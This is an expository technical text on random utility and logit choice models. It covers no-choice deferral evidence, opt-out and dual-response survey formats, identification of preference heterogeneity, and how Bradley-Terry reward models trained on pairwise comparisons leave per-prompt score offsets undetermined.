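The random utility model predicts that adding a product can't raise the share of shoppers who choose "none", just as adding a train can't raise the share of commuters who walk. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested this with students who imagined shopping for products such as laptops and answering machines. He randomly assigned them to see one attractive product, two equally attractive products, or an attractive product and an inferior one. They could always decline and keep looking. The table averages his results over four types of product.

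| Products on offer | Declined, first experiment (190 students) | Declined, second experiment (300 students) |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 41% | 36% |
| Two equally attractive products | 52% | 47% |
| One attractive and one inferior product | 28% | 18% |

The rise in the second row contradicts the model. The fall in the third row would be consistent with it if the extra buyers had wanted the inferior product, but in the second experiment the share choosing the attractive product rose from 65% to 74%, which no random utility model allows. Dhar's explanation is that people compare the products and hesitate to commit when neither is clearly better.

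Another possible explanation is that seeing two good products leads people to expect more good ones elsewhere. Dhar therefore began the second experiment by showing every student the same five products, and the pattern remained.

He also varied the task while keeping the products the same. When 190 students chose between two evenly matched options, 38% declined. Among those who first rated how each feature affected their choice, which made the options seem closer in overall appeal, 55% declined. In another experiment, letting students take both options cut the share who declined from 45% to 23%. That result is weaker evidence because "both" is a new alternative, and under the random utility model a new alternative can draw people away from "none".

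Later evidence casts doubt on the central finding. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) reanalyses published data and reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. It re-examines three claims: that people defer more when they face two options with a trade-off than when they face one option, that they defer more than when one of two options is better in every respect, and that difficult trade-offs cause more deferral than easy ones. The replications were much larger than the original experiments and did not show a robust effect, so an analyst should not assume that close choices cause rejection.

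The random utility model's explanation also has support. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) reviews experiments in which people deferred less when all the options were more desirable, as the model predicts. Bhatia and Mullett's own theory combines both influences. A person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, and defers if this doesn't happen within a time limit. The theory therefore predicts that deferral goes with slow decisions, and Bhatia and Mullett found this relationship in an experiment where people chose both with and without the option to defer.

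People also defer choices for reasons that have little to do with the alternatives. Across the seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), people put off important decisions more often, whatever the choice set contained. Dhar and Nowlis found in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* that time pressure reduced deferral when the choice was hard but not when it was easy. This finding relies on the same idea of difficulty that the replications cast doubt on.

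### When the zero point moves

In *The Decision-Conflict Logit*, Gerasimou (2020) models how people may reject every alternative because the decision is hard. The offered alternatives have fixed utilities, as in the ordinary logit, but the utility of the outside option can vary between choice sets, and a high value can represent a hard decision.

Suppose V(neither) is −2.5, as in the earlier example, but raters find it hard to choose between A and B, which adds 1.5 to the utility of rejecting both. An analyst who doesn't know this estimates V(neither) as −1.0.

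| Quantity | Without the difficulty | As the analyst estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who reject both replies | 21% | 55% |
| Length at which an error-free reply breaks even | 625 words | 250 words |
| Raters who would accept A if it were offered alone | 62% | 27% |
| Value of having both replies on offer | 385 words | 149 words |
| Share choosing A among raters who accept a reply | 45% | 45% |
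| Extra words that offset one error | 250 | 250 |

The first four quantities all change because they depend on the zero point. The forecast for A alone is wrong because the difficulty disappears when there is only one reply. The last two quantities don't change, because V(neither) cancels from the odds between A and B.

The trade-off in the last row is safe only if the analyst estimates it from choices between replies. She can also estimate weights from rejections, as in the earlier example, where 8% of raters rejected a pair of 200-word replies and 50% rejected a pair of 800-word replies, which implied a weight of −0.4 per hundred words. Now suppose that a fifth of raters reject everything in protest, while the rest choose as before. The rejection rates become 27% and 60%, and the analyst infers a weight of only −0.24. If she combines this with a weight of −1.0 per error from direct comparisons,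 she will conclude that one error is worth 422 words instead of 250.

Difficulty can distort the weights in the opposite direction. If correcting B's error makes the choice easy, rejecting both replies loses the 1.5 in utility that difficulty had added, and rejections fall from 55% to 12%. An analyst who attributes the whole fall to the removal of the error will estimate a weight of −2.7 per error, although the choices between A and the corrected reply still imply −1.0.

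As raters tire, they choose "neither" more often, as if V(neither) were rising. If the analyst randomises the question order, tired raters won't see systematically different replies from fresh ones. She can then fit a separate constant for "neither" in each part of the survey and use the one from the early questions as her estimate of the zero point.

Even direct comparisons can mislead if the raters who reject both replies would have split between A and B differently from the other raters. The ordinary logit assumes they would have split the same way, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

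### Forced and unforced choices

Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, found that a no-choice option takes people from options that are average on every attribute more than in proportion to those options' shares. Bhatia and Mullett illustrate this with one option that scores 5 on each of two attributes and another that scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second. When people can defer, the balanced option's share falls relative to the extreme one's.

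Dhar and Simonson also found that a no-choice option weakened the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often because it is in the middle of the range. Their explanation is that undecided people settle for a safe middle option when they have to choose and opt out when they don't. If so, estimates from forced choices overstate the appeal of middle options in settings where people can decline to choose.

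A disproportionate loss rules out the ordinary logit with the same weights for everyone, but not random utility models in general. People who are lukewarm about everything may also prefer balanced options, and a model with correlated errors or varying weights can represent this.

*The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) shows how much the two formats can differ, using answers from 781 people with type 2 diabetes in a Dutch health survey. Each respondent did nine tasks twice, once with an opt-out and once without, comparing two lifestyle programmes in each task. The programmes differed in their menus, exercise schedules, consultations, expected weight loss and cost. About half the questionnaires began with the opt-out tasks and the rest with the forced choices.

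Respondents who could opt out did so in 46% of their answers on average. About 22% of them always opted out and 23% never did. The researchers used the answers from each format to estimate willingness to pay per year.

| Change in the programme | Forced choice | With an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| General instead of flexible exercise schedule | €44 | €19 |
| Individual consultations instead of groups of ten | €114 | €134 |
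| Ten kilograms of extra weight loss | €77 | €98 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. The attributes had the same order of importance in both formats, with cost and weight loss mattering most. But a designer deciding whether a general exercise schedule is worth €30 a year would reach opposite conclusions from the two formats.

Veldwijk and colleagues argue that many respondents opted out for reasons other than disliking the programmes. They point out that less educated respondents and those who saw the opt-out tasks first opted out more often. They suggest that doing the forced-choice tasks first gave people practice, which made the opt-out tasks easier. If so, practice outweighed any fatigue. But each respondent saw the same nine tasks in both formats, so some who did the forced-choice tasks first may have repeated their earlier choices.

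The effect of order on the zero point is also unclear. In the fitted models, the constant for joining a programme rather than opting out was 0.11 for people who saw the opt-out first and −0.91 for those who saw it second. Taken alone, these constants would imply that the second group opted out more often, but it opted out less often.

Other answers in the survey support the simpler explanation that many people did not want a programme. Before the choice tasks, 54% of respondents said they would probably or certainly not join one, whatever it offered. Excluding them did not notably change the results, and neither did excluding everyone who always opted out, so the estimated trade-offs did not depend much on people who rejected programmes in general.

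The researchers also conclude that IIA fails, because in 13 of the 18 tasks the percentages moving from each programme to the opt-out differed by more than 5%. If these are percentages of all respondents, the evidence is weak, because IIA requires each programme to lose the same fraction of its own choosers. For example, if 70% choose one programme in the forced task and 30% the other, and half of each group then opts out, the programmes lose 35 and 15 percentage points, as IIA predicts.

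### Learning about the market from the survey

To decide whether to keep her money, a shopper has to compare the products on offer with what she could buy elsewhere. Respondents who don't know the market may guess at it from the survey itself. *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis* (Hung, Kurz and colleagues, 2025) found that respondents inferred market prices from the products they saw. The study covered a new type of product in three European countries and an established one in the United States, where the researchers compared three ways of informing respondents about the market.

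Not knowing about competing products and prices affected the estimated values of brands but not of other features. A shift in the zero point could explain this if the model measures every brand against the no-choice option. A change in what respondents expect to find elsewhere would then change all the brand values but cancel out of the differences between features.

In an earlier experiment, however, Chwalek, Bailey and Allenby varied the information they gave respondents about tooth-whitening products, and the estimates hardly changed (Sawtooth Software conference proceedings, 2020). They concluded that screening for people who already bought such products was enough. Bailey and Allenby also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which reports that learning can cause problems even in familiar markets, though it is especially problematic for new products. Screening is therefore a reasonable first step,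 but an analyst who needs brand values should also test whether those values change when respondents receive market information.

### The dual-response format

The dual-response format asks two questions, so that it still yields a comparison when someone rejects all the alternatives. The rater first chooses between A and B, then says whether she would actually take the reply she chose. In another version, the second question offers A and B again, along with "neither".

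The dual-response format collects a comparison every time but requires an extra question. How much information this adds depends on how many people opt out. At the diabetes survey's 46% opt-out rate, a single question with an opt-out would need about 1.9 times as many answers as a forced choice to compare the programmes equally precisely.

In *The No-Choice Option and Dual Response Choice Designs*, Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006) compared dual response, which asks two questions, with the usual single question. Their simulations confirmed that dual response can give more precise estimates when many people choose "none". They then used both formats in conjoint studies and found little sign of systematic bias from asking two questions. Dual response therefore seems to add information without changing the estimates much, although the conjoint studies had no known true weights against which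 to check either format.

The format also shows which reply the rejecters would have chosen. In the ordinary logit, how good a rater finds her preferred reply does not depend on which reply it is, so raters who choose A first should reject it at the same rate as raters who choose B first reject B. The table compares this prediction, for V(neither) = −2.5, with an invented result that violates it.

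| Answers from 1,000 raters | Logit prediction | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A, then accept it | 354 | 386 |
| Choose A, then reject it | 96 | 64 |
| Choose B, then accept it | 432 | 400 |
| Choose B, then reject it | 118 | 150 |

The logit predicts that 21% of people will reject their choice, whether they chose A or B. In the invented result, 14% of those who choose A reject it, compared with 27% of those who choose B. With a single question, the analyst would see only 386 choices of A, 400 of B and 214 rejections, and would estimate that V(B) exceeds V(A) by 0.04 instead of 0.2. If she knew from other questions that the weight per error was −1.0, she would conclude that one error is worth 290 words, whereas the first answers in the dual-response format still give 250.

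Whether 250 is the better figure depends on who rejects. If the rejecters have real preferences between A and B, their first answers belong in the estimate. If they would otherwise have opted out because they couldn't decide, their first answers may be guesses or safe choices, and including them brings back the bias that Dhar and Simonson found in forced choices. The analyst can fit the weights with and without the rejecters' first answers. If both fits give the same trade-offs, she doesn't have to decide which explanation is right.

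The order of the questions may also matter. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, compared the usual no-choice option with a format in which people decide whether to buy before they decide what to buy. They argue that the two formats lead people to evaluate the alternatives differently. An analyst forecasting purchases should therefore consider which decision comes first in the market.

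### Finding out why people reject

Dual response protects the comparison between alternatives, but people may still reject their chosen alternative in their second answer because of difficulty, fatigue or protest. To correct the zero point, researchers need to reduce these rejections or have information that identifies them.

Practice may reduce the difficulty. Dhar asked students how much extra they would pay for a better level of each feature before they chose between two evenly matched products, and the share who declined to choose fell from 45% to 30%. When one product was clearly better, the share fell only from 19% to 16%, which was not a significant change. This fits the idea that practice helps undecided people, but the evidence comes from two experiments with 190 and 160 students. Veldwijk and colleagues also recommend forced-choice warm-up questions and suggest dual response as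 a quicker alternative.

The choice of questions can work against these remedies. Designers often offer alternatives with similar utilities because close comparisons give more information about the weights, but Veldwijk and colleagues warn that this may also make the tasks harder and increase opting out. An analyst can include some easy comparisons and check whether people reject close pairs more often than the model predicts. The better alternative should be equally good in the close and easy pairs, so that she doesn't mistake low quality for difficulty. If people do reject close pairs more often than predicted, she can let the constant for "neither" depend on how close the alternatives' utilities are.

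The simplest check for protest is to refit the model without the people who reject everything. But someone who rejects all 18 programmes may object to the survey or may just dislike lifestyle programmes, and the choices look the same in both cases. It is right to drop only the protesters, because a forecast of demand has to count people who will never take part. Veldwijk and colleagues therefore recommend asking respondents why they opted out. The analyst can then report the forecast with and without the rejections that people attribute to the survey.

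## When people differ: why pairs of alternatives are not enough

Someone who rejects every lifestyle programme and someone who always joins one probably want different things, but most of the models so far give both the same weights. A mixed logit lets the weights vary between people, so the analyst has to recover a distribution of weights from choice probabilities that are averaged over the population.

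### A distribution of weights

Suppose raters compare equally accurate replies of different lengths. In one population, every rater has a weight of −0.4 per hundred words. In another, half the raters have a weight of −0.83 and the other half don't care about length. The table gives the share choosing the shorter reply.

| Difference in length | Same weight for everyone | Half at −0.83, half at zero |
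|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60% | 60% |
| 300 words | 77% | 71% |
| 1,000 words | 98% | 75% |

The first question can't distinguish the two populations, but the others can. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove a general result of this kind for the multinomial logit. Choice probabilities identify the distribution of weights without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. It is enough for the attributes to vary within a small range. The proof uses the exact form of the logit, so the result depends on the assumed distribution of the errors.

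Identification within a small range is little help in practice. When the replies differ by only 50 words, the predictions for the two populations are less than 0.2 percentage points apart, and distinguishing the populations would take hundreds of thousands of answers. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that the problem is general. In the mixed logit, identification of the share of people whose weight lies below a given value is "necessarily irregular", which means that estimates of that share can't improve at the usual square-root rate as answers accumulate. When an analyst reports that 10% of people have a positive weight on price, that figure may depend heavily on the shape she assumed for the distribution of weights.

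Pairs of equally accurate replies also cannot distinguish indifferent raters from raters evenly divided between length weights of +0.4 and −0.4. Both groups split 50:50, whatever the two lengths are. Offering three equally accurate replies of 200, 500 and 800 words does distinguish them. Indifferent raters choose each reply a third of the time, while the divided raters choose the middle one only 22% of the time and each of the others 39%.

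Pairs can also reveal the division if the replies differ in something all raters judge alike. Suppose every rater has a weight of −1.0 per error. Raters who don't care about length choose an error-free reply over one with a single error 73% of the time, whatever the lengths. Among the divided raters, that share falls to 61% when the replies differ by 500 words in length.

### A distribution of rankings

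That solution requires attributes. If the analyst knows only which reply is which, she can describe each rater by a complete ranking of the replies and try to recover the share of raters with each ranking. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, start from an example by Fishburn in which this fails. Applied to four replies, it compares two populations:

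| Population | Half the raters rank the replies | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In two populations, everyone ranks A and B above C and D. Half of each population prefers A to B, and half prefers C to D. In the first population, the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Both populations produce the same choice shares for every set of alternatives. If a set includes both A and B, each gets half the choices. If it includes only one of them, everyone picks that one, and if it offers only C and D, the choices split evenly. Choice shares therefore can't distinguish the populations, but a developer would need to know which one a rater came from to predict her choice between C and D from her earlier choice between A and B.

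We can turn the first population into the second by having the two kinds of rater swap the bottom halves of their rankings. Caradonna and Turansick prove that whenever two distributions of rankings predict the same choices, a sequence of such swaps turns one into the other.

With three alternatives the problem does not arise, provided the analyst sees choices from every choice set. As Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, the share of people who rank A first, B second and C third is

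P(B from B and C) − P(B from A, B and C)

because these are the people who choose B over C but switch to A when it becomes available. With four or more alternatives, the rankings outnumber the independent facts that choices provide. Seven alternatives have 5,040 possible rankings, for example, but only 441 choice probabilities. Assuming that everyone prefers more of each desirable attribute generally doesn't solve the problem, because people may still rank in any order the alternatives that involve a trade-off.

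Choices from every choice set still identify some useful quantities, such as how many people rank a given alternative first, second or last. They also identify how many people would be better off with one list of options than with another, which may be all a transport planner needs to know before replacing a bus route.

An analyst who wants to identify the whole distribution of rankings can rule some out in advance, but the number she must rule out grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, prove that with n alternatives, an identified model that restricts only which rankings are possible can allow at most (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 of them. This limit permits all 6 rankings of three alternatives, 18 of the 24 rankings of four, 50 of the 120 rankings of five, and less than 0.5% of the rankings of nine. The logit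 avoids the limit by allowing every ranking but determining their shares from a few parameters.

Another approach is to ask each person more than one question, which Sher and colleagues list among the ways to restore identification. In Fishburn's example, asking each rater to compare A with B and then C with D would show which population she belongs to.

### Correlated utilities

The probit also allows every ranking. It assumes that the utilities of the alternatives follow a joint normal distribution across people, so the unknowns are the means, variances and correlations. A positive correlation between two replies means that raters who like one more than average tend to like the other more too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines which choices reveal these correlations.

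Pairwise choices do not. In the probit,

P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / s(A,B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is a mean utility and s(A,B) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. The correlation affects only s(A,B), so a pair reveals the ratio of the mean gap to the spread but neither of them separately. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more alternatives, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit any set of pairwise probabilities, even after the analyst fixes the level and scale. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations.

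The next table shows what a third alternative adds. The utilities of all three replies have the same mean and variance, and B's utility is independent of the other two.

| Correlation between A and C | Any pair | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50:50 | 27.5% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| 0 | 50:50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −0.9 | 50:50 | 37.1% | 25.8% | 37.1% |

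In the first row, A and C are close substitutes, like the red and blue buses, and compete for the same raters.

The proof that best-of-three choices are sufficient starts with three alternatives and the differences between their utilities, A − B, B − C and A − C:

1. The pairwise shares give the ratio of mean to standard deviation for each difference.
2. The formula from Sher and colleagues' analysis turns pairwise and best-of-three shares into the share of people with each ranking. People who rank A, B, C are those for whom A − B and B − C are both positive. Since the ratios from the first step are known, this share depends only on the correlation between the two differences and rises with it, so it reveals the correlation. The other rankings give the remaining correlations.
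3. The third difference is the sum of the first two. We can therefore draw the three differences as the sides of a triangle, with their standard deviations as the lengths and their correlations setting the angles. Known angles fix the triangle's shape, so the standard deviations are known up to a common scale, which is a convention. Multiplying them by the ratios gives the gaps between the means.

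With more than three alternatives, the analyst repeats this for each set of three. The standard deviation of a pair's difference must be the same in every set that contains the pair, which puts all the triangles on the same scale.

Estimating correlations takes many more questions than estimating scores. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that accurate estimates of unrestricted correlations require every pair of replies to appear together in a question repeatedly. With 10,000 replies, there are 50 million pairs, and a question with three replies covers only three of them, so the analyst needs at least 17 million different questions. Connecting a comparison graph takes only roughly 46,000 random pairs. Expressing the correlations through a small number of attributes would reduce the number of questions needed.

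Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method on people's rankings or ratings of sushi, jokes and films. Each probit model used one person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person preferred. A logit's prediction doesn't depend on that ranking, because it has a single score per item for the whole population. The table shows median accuracy for simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, and for four of the 16 versions of the real data.

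| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Sushi, items ranked by everyone | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59% | 55% | 59% |

The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 versions. In the simulations it also found correlations that did not exist, so fitting correlations to data that can't identify them seems to make the model worse. Training the probit on best-of-three choices fixed this, but in the table it beat the logit only on the sushi data. The researchers attribute this to some items being more popular than others, which a model with one score per item already captures.

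Correlations matter more when choosing a set of items to offer. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the best pair under the logit was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular. Under the best-of-three probit, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna. Sea urchin divides people, but it appeals to those who care less for tuna, so more people found their favourite on the second menu.

### Whether "neither" can be the third alternative

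A question that offers A, B and "neither" also has three alternatives, and the theorem applies to any three with jointly normal utilities. The following count, which is not in Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' paper but follows from their model, shows whether the question provides enough information.

Subtracting the utility of "neither" from the utilities of the other two options leaves two means, two variances and one covariance. Fixing the scale removes one of these, so there are four unknowns. The analyst compares this number with the number of free frequencies, which are those that can't be worked out from the others.

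| Questions | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or neither | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus A or B | 3 | 4 |
| The same, plus A or neither, and B or neither | 5 | 4 |

Adding "neither" to a comparison is therefore not enough. Even the dual-response format reaches only the second row. The analyst must also find out how many raters would accept each reply on its own.

The count is the same for three replies, so a best-of-three question alone isn't enough for them either. The proof above also uses the pairwise shares. Asking raters to rank all three replies would supply all five frequencies at once. With four replies, there are eight unknowns and the four possible best-of-three questions give eight frequencies, so the count no longer rules out best-of-three questions alone, but it doesn't prove that they are enough.

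If the analyst asks the full set of questions for every pair of replies, she can recover the correlations without showing three replies together, because "neither" gives all the replies a common point of comparison. But these are correlations between the replies' advantages over "neither". Two replies may have correlated advantages because raters who like one like the other, or because raters differ in how content they are to go without an answer. Choices can't separate these explanations, because they don't reveal the level of anyone's utility.

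Difficult choices are a more serious problem. Suppose "neither" takes B's place in the table of correlations, alongside A and C. If tastes are independent, a third of raters reject both replies. If difficulty raises that share to 45% but has no effect when only one reply is on offer, the frequencies are the same as for a correlation of 0.9. The fifth frequency, normally a check on the model, does not reveal that the cause is difficulty rather than correlated tastes.

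### One reward function for raters who disagree

Developers usually pool the answers of many raters and fit a single score to each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what that score represents when raters want different things. They treat a rater's identity as hidden context, information that affects her answers but is not given to the reward model.

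One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, who have low incomes. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 1.2. But if all users choose the reply they prefer, 80% choose the one that leaves the grant out, and a Bradley-Terry model scores that reply higher by log 4, or 1.39. The difference in scores would be the same if the low-income students gained only 0.1.

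Average utility depends on a convention for comparing one person's gain with another's. Someone has to choose that convention, because people's choices don't reveal it. For example, dividing every low-income student's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, but mentioning the grant then lowers average utility by 0.6.

With more than two replies, the scores rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another reply drawn at random from the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model produces this ranking if it can give each reply any score and has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Halpern and colleagues trace the result to earlier work on paired comparisons and give a short proof. When the scores fit best, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual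 one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so replies that win more often on average get higher scores.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

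The model scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to each of the others. It predicts that 42% of raters choose A over B, when 60% do. Without C, it would score A higher than B. C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B that nobody would choose over B, and its only effect is to add comparisons that B wins easily. Halpern and colleagues call this sensitivity to clones and consider it a particular risk for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone has to define which replies count as similar.

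If a developer first replaces the answers for each pair with the majority's choice, the result is a different rule, which ranks replies by how many pairs they win and puts A first. The majority could also put A first under the Borda count by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The counts would then be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C.

The same rule can help a minority. Suppose the college chatbot has ten candidate replies. The 80% of users with high incomes rank the reply about the grant one place below the reply without it, while the 20% with low incomes rank it first and the other last. The reply about the grant loses one place with each high-income user and gains nine with each low-income user, so it gets the higher score. The number of replies ranked between the two is a rough measure of how much low-income users care, but it depends on which replies the developer included.

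Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do rank replies by average utility when raters' departures from the average are independent across replies and have the same distribution for each reply, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The grant violates the requirement that the distributions be the same, because opinions differ much more about it than about an ordinary reply. The same paper also proves that no method that receives only anonymous pairwise comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every case.

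Their experiment used a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
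| Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined model was a compromise between two criteria that it could not distinguish in the data. This shows that hidden context matters in real data, but doesn't directly test the Borda result. A separate simulation did test it, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues survey later work that bounds how far the highest-scoring reply can fall short of the best average utility. The bound holds if every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and her choices follow a logit. It is looser when choices are less noisy, because less noisy choices carry less information about the strength of preferences. The bound also relies on the 0-to-1 range to make different raters' utilities comparable.

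The number of comparisons each rater makes also matters. With one per rater, a 50:50 split may come from indifferent raters or from two opposed camps, as with the raters divided over length. If utility is a weighted sum of known attributes, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the distribution of rater types. A developer can collect this data while still showing raters two replies at a time, but has to record which answers came from the same person.

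## Which limits carry over to reward models trained on comparisons

A developer who trains a reward model on raters' comparisons fits the same logit as an analyst studying commuters' choices, so the limits on level and scale also apply to the model's scores. The limit on level is stricter for reward models because raters usually compare responses to the same prompt.

### A separate constant for every prompt

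Let r(x, y) be the score that the network gives to response y to prompt x. If a rater chooses y₁ over y₂, the standard training loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the log-likelihood. Now add an offset c(x) to every score for prompt x, with a different offset for each prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes

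[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so the loss stays the same whatever the offsets are. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out, the offsets also have no effect on how often a model ranks pairs of responses as raters do, which is what common benchmarks of reward models measure.

Suppose raters compare replies A and B to one prompt, and replies G and H to another. G and H are both 250 words long, but G has no errors and H has one.

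| Reply | Prompt | Score | Score with an offset of 3 for the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | First | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| G | Second | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| H | Second | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With either set of scores, the model predicts that 45% of raters choose A over B and 73% choose G over H. But adding the offset moves G from first to third when all four are ranked by score.

The responses to each prompt form a separate part of the comparison graph. With 10,000 prompts and two responses to each, the network assigns 20,000 scores, but raters' choices identify only the 10,000 differences between paired responses. This leaves 10,000 numbers undetermined, one level for each prompt. If the graph were connected, only the overall level would be undetermined.

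Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that raters typically compare each response only once, so even responses to the same prompt fall into separate pairs. More data could fix this, since raters could also compare responses from different pairs, but no number of comparisons within prompts would reveal the offsets.

### How a network links prompts

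A reward model applies one function to all prompts, which lets it predict preferences between responses it has never seen, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. The shared function also links scores across prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the example of changing one word in a prompt without changing its meaning, which probably won't change which responses are helpful. A network tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, so the two versions of the prompt will have similar offsets. If the network has learned to subtract 1.0 per error whatever the prompt, its scores for accurate replies to quite different prompts may also be close.

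However, this link comes from the network, not the raters. Adding 0.01 to the reward for every word in the prompt would give another smooth function that fits the comparisons equally well. The same problem arises in the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features. A feature such as "the prompt is about medicine" has the same value for both responses, so the loss doesn't depend on its weight. The weight keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer penalises large weights, which gives a normalisation that nobody chose deliberately.

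Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, a network's scores approach it, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their result bounds the error for the kinds of pairs that raters compare. If the two responses in each pair always share a prompt, the result doesn't cover differences between prompts, and the constant can vary from one prompt to the next.

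Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler training method that treats each response separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. This fixes the offsets, but only by convention. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the predicted chance of winning averages one half for every prompt. A mediocre response therefore scores well if the other responses to its prompt are poor.

### Comparisons across prompts

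A more direct way to link prompts is to show a rater two prompts, each with one response, and ask which response is better. Repeated comparisons of B with G, for example, would identify the difference between their prompts' offsets. For 10,000 prompts, 9,999 such links could connect the whole graph.

Sun and colleagues recommend these cross-prompt comparisons for another reason. When one language model writes both responses to a prompt, the responses tend to be similar in quality, so raters often choose the worse one. In one of their examples, the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the scale of the raters' logistic noise, and raters choose the better response 67.5% of the time. If average quality varied between prompts by the same amount, the quality gaps in cross-prompt comparisons would be larger, and raters would choose the better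 response 72.5% of the time.

The researchers tested the idea on six language models and two public datasets, one about helpful responses and one about harmless ones. In place of raters, an existing reward model with added noise supplied 40,000 comparisons, either within prompts or across them. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt and measured how much this raised the score given by the original reward model. Training on comparisons across prompts raised the score more than training on comparisons within prompts.

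To find out why, they varied the pairs within prompts. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training within prompts often produced reward models that hardly helped, and adding comparisons across prompts improved the results substantially. Comparisons across prompts were much less necessary when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so comparisons across prompts may often help in practice.

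This experiment does not test whether the offsets became more accurate, because picking the best response to one prompt doesn't depend on them. The simulated raters also had an advantage over people because they already had a score for every response to every prompt. A person choosing between an adequate proof and an excellent limerick has to decide what "better" means across the two tasks.

*Reviving The Classics* states explicitly that comparisons across prompts make sense if people's judgements come from a single reward function that covers all prompts. Even then, the function may change so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns about one is little help with another. Comparing responses to similar questions, as Yin and colleagues did in a 2024 method called RPO, is easier for both the rater and the network.

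### Uses in which the offset cancels

The most common uses of a reward model don't need the offsets. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on how their rewards rank.

Training a language model against the scores is less obvious, because it covers many prompts at once. Developers usually look for the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the language model gives each response, that maximises

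average score − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this training, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) over all possible responses to the prompt. To see that the offset cancels, replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x):

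1. The numerator is multiplied by exp(c(x) / τ).
2. Every term in Z(x) is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio is unchanged.

The offsets can still affect training. Developers estimate each update from a sample of responses, and large offsets can make these estimates noisier. One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the offset first, as Wang and colleagues did in 2025 for offsets due to prompt templates.

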